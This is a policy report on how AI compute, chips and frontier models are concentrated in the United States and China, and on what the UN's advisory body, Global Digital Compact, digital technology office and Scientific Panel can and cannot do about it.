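# The United Nations and the concentration of AI capability

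## Who holds AI capability, and what powers the United Nations has

A few companies in the United States and China hold most of the computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) and build most of the leading models. Most other countries can use these models but cannot build or inspect them. The United Nations, which has 193 member states, took up the problem in 2023. Since then its Secretary-General has convened an advisory body and proposed a fund to help poorer countries catch up. Its members have adopted a non-binding agreement, the Global Digital Compact, and have set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

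These efforts address the concentration of AI capability. Few firms and countries hold the means to build the most advanced AI (computing power, chips, data, talent and the models themselves). How far the UN can change that depends on exactly what they hold and on what legal powers the UN's organs have.

### What a frontier model takes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer runs a vast body of text, images and code through a program and adjusts the program's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts that material well. The developer then trains it further on tasks and feedback. All this training requires compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The compute comes from many thousands of specialised chips connected in a data centre to work as one machine.

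*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of these machines. The largest in the dataset as of March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 American households. Its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, while the most expensive government machines cost about $600 million each. The hardware cost of the leading machines had nearly doubled every year since 2019. Over the same years, companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% to about 80%. Pilz and colleagues trace the American lead to this shift, since the companies that dominate AI development and cloud computing are mostly American. Countries that were once strong in public supercomputing, such as Britain, Germany and Japan, now play a marginal role.

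Very few firms carry out each step of making AI chips. NVIDIA, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Each of the three has 80% or more of the world market for its step, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of forty experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. TSMC also joins the finished processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data quickly. *AI Chip Components*, from the research group Epoch AI, tracks wafers, packaging and memory as the critical components. The top three firms together hold over 60% of each of the markets for memory, cloud computing and access to models over the internet, according to the Panel.

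Data and engineering talent are the other main inputs. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number moving there had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Within North America, talent has moved from universities to companies. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020, according to a policy brief from UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body.

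Spending on AI is also concentrated in industry. According to the brief, industry spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide in 2021, while US government agencies outside the Defense Department invested $1.5 billion and the European Commission $1.1 billion. China is a partial exception, since its state-backed initiatives put $210 billion into AI-related firms over about a decade.

UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) found that 100 companies account for over 40% of the world's business investment in research and development. About half of them are based in the United States and 13% in China, and no other developing country has a company on the list. But these figures cover 2022 spending on all kinds of research, including drugs and cars. Software and computer services, the industry that does most AI development, made up only about a quarter of the 100 companies' spending.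 American companies account for more than 80% of that quarter, which is a closer but still loose measure of their share in AI.

A country that cannot build a frontier model may still be able to use a good open-weight model, which is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. Its users can keep sensitive data in their own country, and the developer cannot cut off their access. They cannot reproduce the model, however, because that also takes the training data and compute. The AI divide is the gap between countries in access to AI and in the capacity to build, test, adapt and govern it. Open-weight models narrow the gap in access but do much less to narrow the gap in capacity.

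### How concentrated is it?

The Panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. Private firms made 91% of these models. The compute shares come from Pilz and colleagues' dataset, and the model counts from Stanford's AI Index.

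That dataset is narrower than "the 500 largest" implies. Pilz and colleagues searched the web and existing lists for publicly documented machines, and counted any that had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading machine when it opened. After they removed duplicates, planned systems and doubtful cases, 470 machines remained for calculating the country shares as of March 2025. They estimate that these machines provide between 10 and 20% of the world's capacity, and a single addition could noticeably change the distribution. Coverage also varies by company. The dataset includes about 43% of Meta's computing power, 20% of Microsoft's, none of Apple's, and less than 4% of the chips that Google designs for itself.

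China's capability is the hardest to measure. Its share in the dataset was about 40% at the start of 2022 and 15% three years later, and Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the earlier peak was real. Chinese owners have had reason not to disclose new supercomputers, since announcing them often led to American sanctions. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's cluster data, advises readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. However, Pilz and colleagues found that their dataset captured 10 to 20% of an outside estimate of China's total, about the same as for the United States. If so, the gaps in the data would not bias the comparison between the two countries much.

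The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. In 16-bit arithmetic, the format used for the 75% and 15% figures, American machines had roughly five times the power of Chinese ones. H100-equivalents express a machine's power as a number of NVIDIA's H100 chips and account for faster low-precision arithmetic. By that measure, the dataset lists 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

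In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reported a newer estimate, based instead on customs records and Chinese production data, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Its agreement with the 2025 dataset is reassuring, but the two are not fully independent, because three of the four people behind that dataset list Epoch AI as an affiliation, and much of the public evidence traces back to Epoch AI. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure more uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, within a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The American share seems accurate to within several percentage points, but the Chinese share could be off by a good deal more.

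Both will also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, about four-fifths of the world's AI compute in December 2026 would have reached buyers after the March 2025 snapshot.

The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers, gives a rough, illustrative way to put these shares on one scale. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of everyone in a market, so it equals 10,000 for a single holder and 100 for a hundred equal holders. For compute, the United States contributes 75² = 5,625 and China 15² = 225, totaling 5,850. The remaining 10% adds almost nothing if many countries share it and 100 if one country has it all, so the index is between 5,850 and 5,950. For models, the shares are 55.1%, 32.7% and 12.1% (59, 35 and 13 out of 107). The squares of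 the first two add up to about 4,110, and the rest of the world can add at most 148.

| What is counted | United States | China | Rest of world | Index by country | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power by location, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 5,850–5,950 | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI compute by destination, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | 5,280–5,610 | Epoch AI |
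| Notable models by country of developer, 2025 | 55% | 33% | 12% | 4,110–4,260 | The Panel |

American merger guidelines from 2023 call a market with an index above 1,800 highly concentrated, and every row is far above that. But the guidelines are meant for firms, not countries, and concentration is much lower when measured by firm. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints and industrial policy, puts the index for frontier models at about 490 by developer in 2025, equivalent to some twenty developers of equal size. By country, the paper's index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, though the last figure rests on only 23 models released by July. Many developers compete, nearly all of them in the United States and China. A business choosing a supplier therefore has many options, but the country index is more relevant to a government that fears a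 decision in Washington or Beijing.

### Location, ownership and control

The 75% figure describes where machines are located. An American cloud company might own a data centre in the Gulf, fill it with NVIDIA chips made in Taiwan and rent it to a European laboratory. That compute would count as the Gulf's by location, American by ownership and European by use. The US government could still use its export rules to stop the next shipment of chips.

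American cloud companies often build data centers abroad, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which counts compute by owner, regardless of location. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership of compute is therefore much more concentrated among firms than the release of models is.

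OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known model developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Together with xAI, they probably used fewer than 4 million of the perhaps 16 million then operating worldwide, by an Epoch AI analyst's best guess. Much of the rest served other cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, or Google's and Meta's own laboratories.

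Customers can also rent computing power across borders that chips may not cross. American export controls generally permit Chinese customers to use data centres outside China, subject to some screening, as Epoch AI notes. When they do, their share of use is larger than China's share of machines. Open-weight models can also be used far from where they were trained. On OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity in July 2026 and American developers' models 33%, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. OpenRouter carries only a small part of the world's AI traffic, but the split there is very different from the distribution of data centres.

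Control is the hardest of these to measure, and it matters most for the UN. The Netherlands and Taiwan have far less compute than the United States, yet either could cut off the supply of new chips. Some governments, including those of France, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, have begun to fund domestic AI infrastructure. Pilz and colleagues point out that the United States could withhold chips from such projects if they threatened American dominance. A country can therefore host and even own a data centre but still need another country's permission to get chips for it.

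### What each organ of the UN can do

The UN's founding treaty, the Charter of 1945, gives its organs authority over states but not over companies. Almost everything the UN has done about AI is soft law, meaning declarations, standards and guidelines that influence conduct but are not legally binding.

Countries without frontier models hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote and the United States and China together have two. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter, the Assembly may discuss nearly any matter and make recommendations, but these do not bind members, including those that voted for them. The Assembly has real power over the UN's own affairs. It can create bodies, as it did in August 2025 when resolution 79/325 set up the Panel and the Global Dialogue, and it can set a budget that members are legally required to pay. The United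 States and China still have influence over these affairs, because the United States owes 22% of the regular budget for 2025 to 2027 and China about 20%.

A recommendation can still have some effect. It gives governments common wording that may later appear in national laws or treaties, and it makes open refusal slightly more awkward. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, followed the talks on AI in the UN and other forums up to mid-2025 and concluded that the presence of companies and civil society had not weakened the position of states. In his account, states keep the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiation and what happens to a soft-law commitment afterwards. Their control over what happens afterwards is the weak point, since a government that holds frontier capability can sign a text and then not act on it.

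The Security Council is the UN organ whose decisions all members agree to carry out, under Article 25 of the UN Charter. Once it finds a threat to international peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. It can also set general rules, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could legally do something similar for dangerous uses of AI, or even for very large training runs, if it first found that they threaten peace. Unequal access to computing power would be much harder to classify as such a threat. Such a decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The two countries with 90% of the known compute are both permanent members, so each can veto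 any binding measure against itself.

The Secretariat is the UN's civil service under the Secretary-General, and it includes the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. It can commission studies, invite governments and companies to meetings, write first drafts of texts and propose new institutions. The Secretary-General can also bring a threat to peace before the Security Council under Article 99 of the UN Charter. Writing the first draft gives the Secretariat some influence over the final text, but it cannot require states to accept any of it, and it has no right to enter a data centre or test a model.

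Specialised agencies are separate organisations with their own treaties, members and budgets. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) sets technical standards, and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Their standards and advice are mostly voluntary, although a technical standard can become hard to avoid once national laws or large buyers require it. A few agencies have stronger powers under their founding treaties. The World Health Organization, for example, can adopt health regulations that bind every member that does not opt out in time. No agency has a comparable power over AI models. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records speakers' worries about concentrated compute, talent and data, along with proposals for international computing facilities. ITU can publish such proposals, but it cannot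 make its members pay for the facilities.

Treaties can create inspectors, reporting duties and funds with guaranteed contributions, and the UN often hosts the negotiations. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. In 2017 a conference called by the General Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. An AI treaty without the United States and China could organise the countries that lack frontier models and help them pool money or buy compute together, without changing the position of the largest developers.

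No UN organ can order an AI company to open a model to inspectors, share its chips or delay a release. A government with jurisdiction over the company has to give that order under its own law, and for most frontier developers that is the American or Chinese government.

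## The technology envoy, the advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

The Secretariat's senior official for AI is Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who heads the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Until the end of 2024 his title was Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. He cannot give orders to governments or companies, so any influence he has must come from proposals that governments choose to adopt.

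The seven recommendations in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, are a fair test of that influence. Gill's staff acted as the body's secretariat. The report came out on 19 September, and three days later the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which took up some of the recommendations, weakened others and left one out almost entirely.

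### How an envoy became an office

In July 2018 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Its co-chairs were the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, and Gill was one of the two directors of its secretariat. The panel's June 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, suggested that the UN might appoint a technology envoy with a modest role that did not include making rules. According to UN ODET's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, the envoy could identify problems that needed more cooperation, provide "light-touch coordination" among governments, companies and civil society, and help them comply with norms agreed in other forums.

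ICANNWiki's *Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* recounts that Guterres took up the idea in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which made the post official. The Roadmap also contained the first proposal for an advisory body on AI, three years before Guterres created one.

In January 2021 Guterres appointed Fabrizio Hochschild, a Chilean UN official who had worked on the Roadmap, as technology envoy. Within days the UN placed him on leave pending an internal investigation, and Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, another UN official, ran the office as acting envoy for more than a year. Guterres named Gill to the post in June 2022. Gill had been India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 2016 to 2018, and his doctoral thesis was about nuclear learning in multilateral forums. He therefore came to AI from arms control, where diplomats spend years negotiating texts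 that the most heavily armed states may refuse to sign.

In the Global Digital Compact, governments requested a proposal for a more permanent office that would absorb the envoy's staff and coordinate digital work across the UN. The Assembly approved it on 24 December 2024, and the Office opened on 1 January 2025, a year before the deadline in the UN's progress tracker, *Follow-up and review action 10*. In its opening announcement, *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025), the Office named follow-up to the Compact, including the Compact's decisions on AI governance, as a key focus.

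The change will matter once Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. An envoy is a personal appointee, and a new Secretary-General could leave the post empty. The Office exists under Assembly resolution 79/258, so closing it would take another decision by the members. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) makes the same point about the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which also rests on an Assembly resolution, and adds that a successor could still give it a low priority. A new Secretary-General could give the Office a low priority too.

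Some people who work on internet policy doubted that the UN needed a technology office inside the Secretariat. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Governance Needs the IGF* argued that the Internet Governance Forum deserved the support more. The Forum is a UN meeting, held every year since 2006, in which engineers, companies and activists take part on nearly equal terms with governments. A Secretariat office works for the Secretary-General and the member states, so the objection was partly about who would be in charge.

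### Its tasks, staff and money

UN ODET's *Who we are* lists the Office's five tasks: advising the UN's leadership on technology, speaking for digital cooperation, arranging discussions among governments and others, coordinating the UN's agencies and supporting the Compact. To do this work, the Office can convene people, write first drafts, run the secretariats of other bodies and look for donors. It has staff in New York, Geneva and Valencia.

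Like the rest of the Secretariat, the Office has no authority over states or companies. Chatham House considers it the part of the UN best placed to coordinate follow-up to the Global Dialogue, but says the Dialogue cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. Even within the UN, the Office can coordinate agencies such as ITU and UNESCO but cannot direct them.

The Office also started smaller than Guterres had planned. His *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (November 2024) set out a plan to convert positions that the envoy's office already had and add ten new posts. The Assembly's advisory committee on budgets recommended against all ten, including a director and three staff for policy research and support. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, from a civil-society project on digital policy, quotes the committee's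 reasons. The committee wanted a map of other UN bodies' existing coordination, so that the Office would not duplicate it, and a better explanation for the large increase in policy research and support. The Assembly followed the committee's advice to start the Office with the converted posts and reconsider its size in the next budget.

The United Nations first proposed additional resources for the Office in 2026. Its revised proposal then cut the overall regular budget by 15.1% and the number of posts by 18.8%, compared with 2025. These totals do not show how the Office itself was affected, but they make a large policy staff unlikely.

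The Office needs voluntary donations for work beyond its core. Donors funded the advisory body's secretariat, for example, which sat in the envoy's office. This arrangement lets the Office start work without waiting for a budget vote, but donors can also decline to fund work they do not like.

Raising larger sums has been harder. The advisory body found that the Joint SDG Fund, which supports the UN's development goals, had collected $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023. Companies had given the fund $83,155 since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or the first part of 2024. The body estimated that helping countries build AI capacity would take between $350 million and $1 billion a year, part of it in services donated by companies. The upper figure is a seventh of the estimated hardware cost of xAI's Colossus, the largest machine in the 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers.

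### The advisory body

Guterres set up the advisory body in October 2023 for an initial year. He chose its members from government nominations and a public call. The body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025). The 39 include Gill, who was also the body's secretary.

The advisory body's co-chairs were Carme Artigas, who had been Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Its members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI; Natasha Crampton of Microsoft; Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan, two Chinese scholars of AI policy; and several academics known for criticising the industry. All served in a personal capacity. Their final report records a majority view, and no member had to agree with every point.

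The body's terms of reference invited it to consider a new international agency for AI, and its interim report of December 2023 moved partly in that direction. The report set out five principles, among them that AI governance should be inclusive and in the public interest. It also ranked seven possible functions for international institutions by "hardness". The softest was scanning the horizon and building scientific consensus. The next five were compatible rules; common standards; help with developing and using AI; shared data, compute and talent; and reporting with peer review. The hardest was setting norms and holding states to them.

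The advisory body's consultations included more than 250 written submissions, meetings with over 500 experts and more than 40 events with governments and others. Some participating groups wanted an institution with "muscle and teeth". But the body concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency able to monitor, verify and enforce, that such an agency would first need treaty obligations to enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It limited itself to what it thought the UN could realistically achieve within a year. It left open the idea of creating an agency later if developers came close to building AI that nobody could control or contain, or began to deploy systems that investigators could not trace to any person, company or state.

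The advisory body had already removed most of what a powerful state might have objected to before governments saw its final report. Comparing that report with the Compact therefore understates how much the UN's political limits shaped the proposals.

The seven recommendations that remained were these:

- an international scientific panel to assess AI's capabilities, risks and opportunities;
- a policy dialogue, twice a year, among governments and others;
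- an exchange where standards bodies would keep a common register of definitions and technical standards;
- a network of centres to train people and give them access to compute and data;
- a global fund to pay for such access in countries that cannot afford it;
- a framework of common principles, model contracts and exchanges for AI training data;
- a small AI office in the Secretariat to support the rest.

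### How the body counted 118 countries

The report's most widely quoted finding is that 118 of the UN's 193 members were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. The seven were the OECD AI principles (2019), the G20 AI principles (2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), the Global Partnership on AI's ministerial declaration (2022), the G7 ministers' statement (2023), the Bletchley Declaration from the British AI safety summit (2023) and the ministerial declaration from the Seoul summit (2024).

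A country counted as a party only if it had itself endorsed the relevant document or, for the convention, taken part in the drafting. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union was not enough. The results varied widely by region.

| UN regional group | Members | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
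| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

A further 21 countries had joined only one initiative, so 139 of the 193 had joined at most one. Only the members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all seven. Since one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, no other country could have joined all seven, and this half of the finding follows largely from the choice of sample.

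The choice also affects the figure of 118 countries that were party to nothing in the sample. The body left out regional agreements and everything the UN itself had produced, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, so including them would have reduced the figure to zero. The exclusion is defensible because the body wanted to know whether anything outside the UN represented the whole world, and plainly nothing did. But the body belonged to the UN and was making a case for it, and the sample helped that case.

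The number of initiatives a country has joined is a poor measure of its AI capability. China, with the second-largest share of the world's computing power, had joined only two of the seven, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration, while Italy had joined them all. Most of the 75 countries that were party to at least one initiative could not build a frontier model. Signing a declaration lets a country take part in discussing the rules, which has some value, but does not provide it with chips.

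The UN treated the two issues as one in its publicity for the report. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* quotes a UN press release stating that the 118 countries are missing from all the sampled forums and that AI's development is "in the hands of a few multinational companies in a few countries." Both problems exist, but admitting all 118 countries to every forum in the sample would not solve the concentration of AI development.

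### From seven recommendations to the Compact

Negotiations on the Compact began well before the advisory body existed. In January 2023 the president of the General Assembly asked Rwanda and Sweden to lead the talks, and Zambia later took Rwanda's place. The "zero draft" appeared in April 2024, and several revisions followed over the summer. Gill's office supported the talks while also serving as the advisory body's secretariat.

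The overlap affected the wording in small ways. The zero draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, contains a warning about the "misuse and missed use" of digital technologies. The advisory body also often uses the phrase "missed uses", meaning benefits that people forgo for lack of trust or capacity. In the May revision, in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the second paragraph is instead about closing digital divides, and it specifically mentions countries with pressing development needs and limited resources. Developing countries had evidently influenced the text by then.

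Members adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation. Russia tried at the last moment to add a clause against UN intervention in states' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the clause.

The next table follows each recommendation from the report through the Compact to late 2026.

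| The advisory body's recommendation | What the Compact did with it | What exists by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel, with a yearly report, quarterly digests and warnings of new risks | Kept. Governments left its terms to later talks | The Panel of 40 experts, appointed in February 2026. It published a preliminary report in July |
| Policy dialogue twice a year, including voluntary reports of serious AI incidents | Kept, without a fixed frequency or the incident reports | The yearly Global Dialogue, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 |
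| Standards exchange | Weakened to an appeal to standards bodies to work together | A shared online database of AI standards, run by ITU and partner organisations |
| Capacity network offering trainers, compute and data | Weakened to partnerships and the use of existing UN mechanisms | Mostly separate training programmes at UN agencies |
| Global fund for AI | Weakened to a request for voluntary financing options | A proposal from the Secretary-General |
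| Framework for AI training data | Dropped in that form. Governments asked for a working group on data governance in general | The working group, due to report by the Assembly session of 2026 to 2027 |
| AI office in the Secretariat | Kept, and widened to all digital technology | The Office, open since January 2025 |

The three recommendations that fared best were for a body to study AI, a meeting to discuss it and an office to support both. They cost little and require no country or company to give up anything. Governments still needed another eleven months to agree on terms for the Panel and the Dialogue, which they did in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325.

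The advisory body's recommendations for moving computing power, money or data to poorer countries ended up weaker. Its report proposed a network of centres, with at least one or two in each region, to give researchers in countries short of compute access to machines elsewhere. The Compact commits to increasing access to open models, training data and compute through partnerships, but it sets no amount or date and places no obligation on any particular government. The advisory body had hoped that the new office would define its proposed fund in the office's first year and that the fund's first projects would have money within six months, but two years later there was still no fund.

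Timing may partly explain this. Governments had the final report for three days before they adopted the Compact, and they usually handle an expensive idea that nobody has costed properly by asking the Secretary-General to propose options. Proposals for the scientific panel and the dialogue had circulated for much longer. Still, a government that strongly supports a fund can pledge money to it at any time, and the request for options did not oblige any government to do so.

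It is harder to judge how much of the outcome was due to Gill. In its entry on the advisory body, the OECD credits the recommendations with having "provided inspiration" for the Compact, which is vague. The final report appeared too late to shape the text directly, so the body could have influenced it only through the interim report and briefings to member states in January, March and April 2024. The body's main ideas were not unique either. Natorski cites a 2023 survey that had already mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions, including bodies to build scientific consensus and to share the benefits of AI. Governments that wanted a scientific panel also had many existing models, above all the climate panel.

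The Compact contains one explicit reference to the body's work. In asking for financing options, governments told the Secretary-General to take account of its recommendation on a global fund. This reference appears beside a recommendation they had just weakened. The rest of the evidence suggests a real but limited influence. Gill's office helped to pick a few ideas from many, put them in a form that diplomats could negotiate over and was ready to carry them out once governments agreed. Without an office doing this, the Panel and the Dialogue would probably have come later or looked different, though whether they came at all depended on the member states.

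### Did the Compact drop the concern about concentration?

*Governing AI for Humanity* contained warnings about AI capability in the hands of a few private corporations. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, Bradley McNeil (2026), a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, writes that these concerns were "largely absent from the adopted text of the Global Digital Compact."

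In its report, the advisory body warned that the development of AI "concentrates power and wealth on a global scale" and wrote that the concentration of decision-making in the industry "cannot be justified". It described two possible futures, one in which fewer and fewer corporations develop ever larger models and one with a varied market of small and medium-sized models. It said its recommendations were meant to make the second more likely.

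In May 2024 Gill's office surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries about 14 kinds of harm. Of these experts, 74% were concerned or very concerned about inequality arising from control and ownership of AI, including the concentration of wealth and power. This ranked third, behind damage to the information people rely on (78%) and the use of AI in war by states (75%). The office invited its own contacts and those of the advisory body, so the survey reflects the opinion of people already involved in such discussions.

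The body's evidence on computing power is also weaker than it looks. The body reported that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. This can be true only if China is not counted as a developing country, though UNCTAD classes it as one. The body also acknowledged in a footnote that the figure is a proxy, since most of the high-performance clusters lack the graphics processors that advanced AI needs.

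The Compact covers the subject much more briefly. One of the principles near its beginning states that fair inclusion in the digital economy requires tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power. This is surprisingly direct for a text that both the United States and China accepted. The wording closely resembles a phrase in the advisory body's summary of its consultations, where stakeholders asked for ways to "address the concentration of technological capacity and market power". The Compact also commits governments to a digital environment in which small businesses can compete.

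The principle concerns the digital economy in general, however, and the section on AI does not return to it. That section covers the capacities of developing countries, human oversight, compatible rules, the Panel and the Dialogue. It treats the AI divide as a shortage to relieve in some countries and does not mention the firms and countries that have the most AI capability. No commitment on AI in the Compact would reduce anyone's share of compute or models, or even require a government to measure it. McNeil's "largely absent" is therefore right, provided that "largely" is read as allowing for the general principle.

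His comparison is less fair to the Compact in another respect, because it suggests that governments discarded a remedy the experts had offered. The advisory body had offered little. It regarded competition policy as a matter for national and regional authorities, and it did not propose limits on company size, a duty to share models or a levy on the largest developers. The fund was to accept voluntary contributions, including compute and models donated by companies, to "put a floor under the AI divide". This would help the countries at the bottom but would not stop the leaders from pulling further ahead. The body acknowledged that it would be unrealistic to promise access to compute that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get.

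The presence of members from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft may have contributed to the advisory body's caution, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and other members had good reason to object. The body's judgment of what governments would accept is enough to explain the caution.

Two of the recommendations were explicitly linked to concentration. The body thought that the fund, by widening access to facilities for developing and testing models, would help with concerns about the disproportionate power of a handful of technology companies. It also expected the framework for training data to "limit further economic concentration". Exclusive data contracts favour companies that can pay for them, and the body wanted model agreements, data trusts and well-run marketplaces so that start-ups in smaller countries could obtain data too. Data trusts would let people pool their data under trustees,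 who would control access on terms set by the data's owners. Governments postponed the fund and dropped the framework. Fewer remedies were therefore lost between the two texts than McNeil implies, but the ones affected were the most relevant to his complaint.

More fundamentally, McNeil argues that spreading AI around the world and challenging its concentration are different aims, and that the UN has consistently pursued the first. He says the UN treats the spread of AI as inevitable and necessary, and so focuses on including more countries in a market that a few companies control. Natorski, who was studying cooperation between states rather than corporate power, found a similar assumption in the Pact for the Future and in OECD texts, which present AI as transforming everything whether or not governments act. This assumption makes it reasonable to ask who is being left behind but gives less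 reason to ask who should own the technology.

The two aims can still overlap. A university that trains its own model on shared public compute depends less on an American or Chinese supplier than one that rents access to a finished product. But the advisory body's plan for contributions in kind would also allow a national AI programme to run on credits donated by a large cloud company, in which case more people use AI and the company gains customers. The Compact allows both approaches. A government that wanted to act on the Compact's sentence about market power would have to use its own competition law, to which the advisory body had already assigned the matter.

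## How the Scientific Panel on AI was set up, and the dispute over it

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution only partly settled who would sit on the Scientific Panel and who could give it instructions. The Panel can publish findings about any company or country, but it has no right to information they keep private.

### What the resolution permits

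The Panel's forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or employers. Under the terms set by the UN General Assembly, they publish one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present it at the Global Dialogue. They may add thematic briefs when they see a need, and their co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

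Reports by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may report, for example, that a single company dominates each of several steps in making AI chips, and may describe how export controls have affected the supply. It must not tell a government to lift the controls or break up a company. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because choosing which options to describe already favours some of them. The Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between frontier developers, governments and scientists, which comes close to recommending a platform that would give the UN more work.

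Members also have to work from existing research. This matters most for frontier models, because their developers hold much of the evidence and decide how much of it to release.

Military AI is outside the Panel's mandate. Secretary-General Guterres seems to have overlooked this when he presented the forty names at the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. When a reporter asked about AI weapons in Gaza, he replied that weaponisation was a major concern and that he hoped the Panel would clarify what was happening. Five months later, the Panel's report excluded military uses, citing the resolution, and also excluded the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. The Panel therefore cannot examine military competition, which is one reason governments want frontier AI.

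The resolution is only four pages long, partly because governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the Panel. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the talks, gives their side in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. These countries wanted a modest channel through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any such channel. Both sides wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies, but they could not agree on a full set of working principles. They therefore adopted a text that Oweke calls vague and left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure.

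Each side gained something from the compromise. After the adoption, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc. Its delegate said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but still demanded help with capacity, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus and recalled that the EU had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first.

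### Forty members from 2,600 applications

The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. About one in 65 was selected. The criteria were expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions, sexes and levels of development. Governments could nominate people, but the Secretary-General only had to give those nominations "due consideration".

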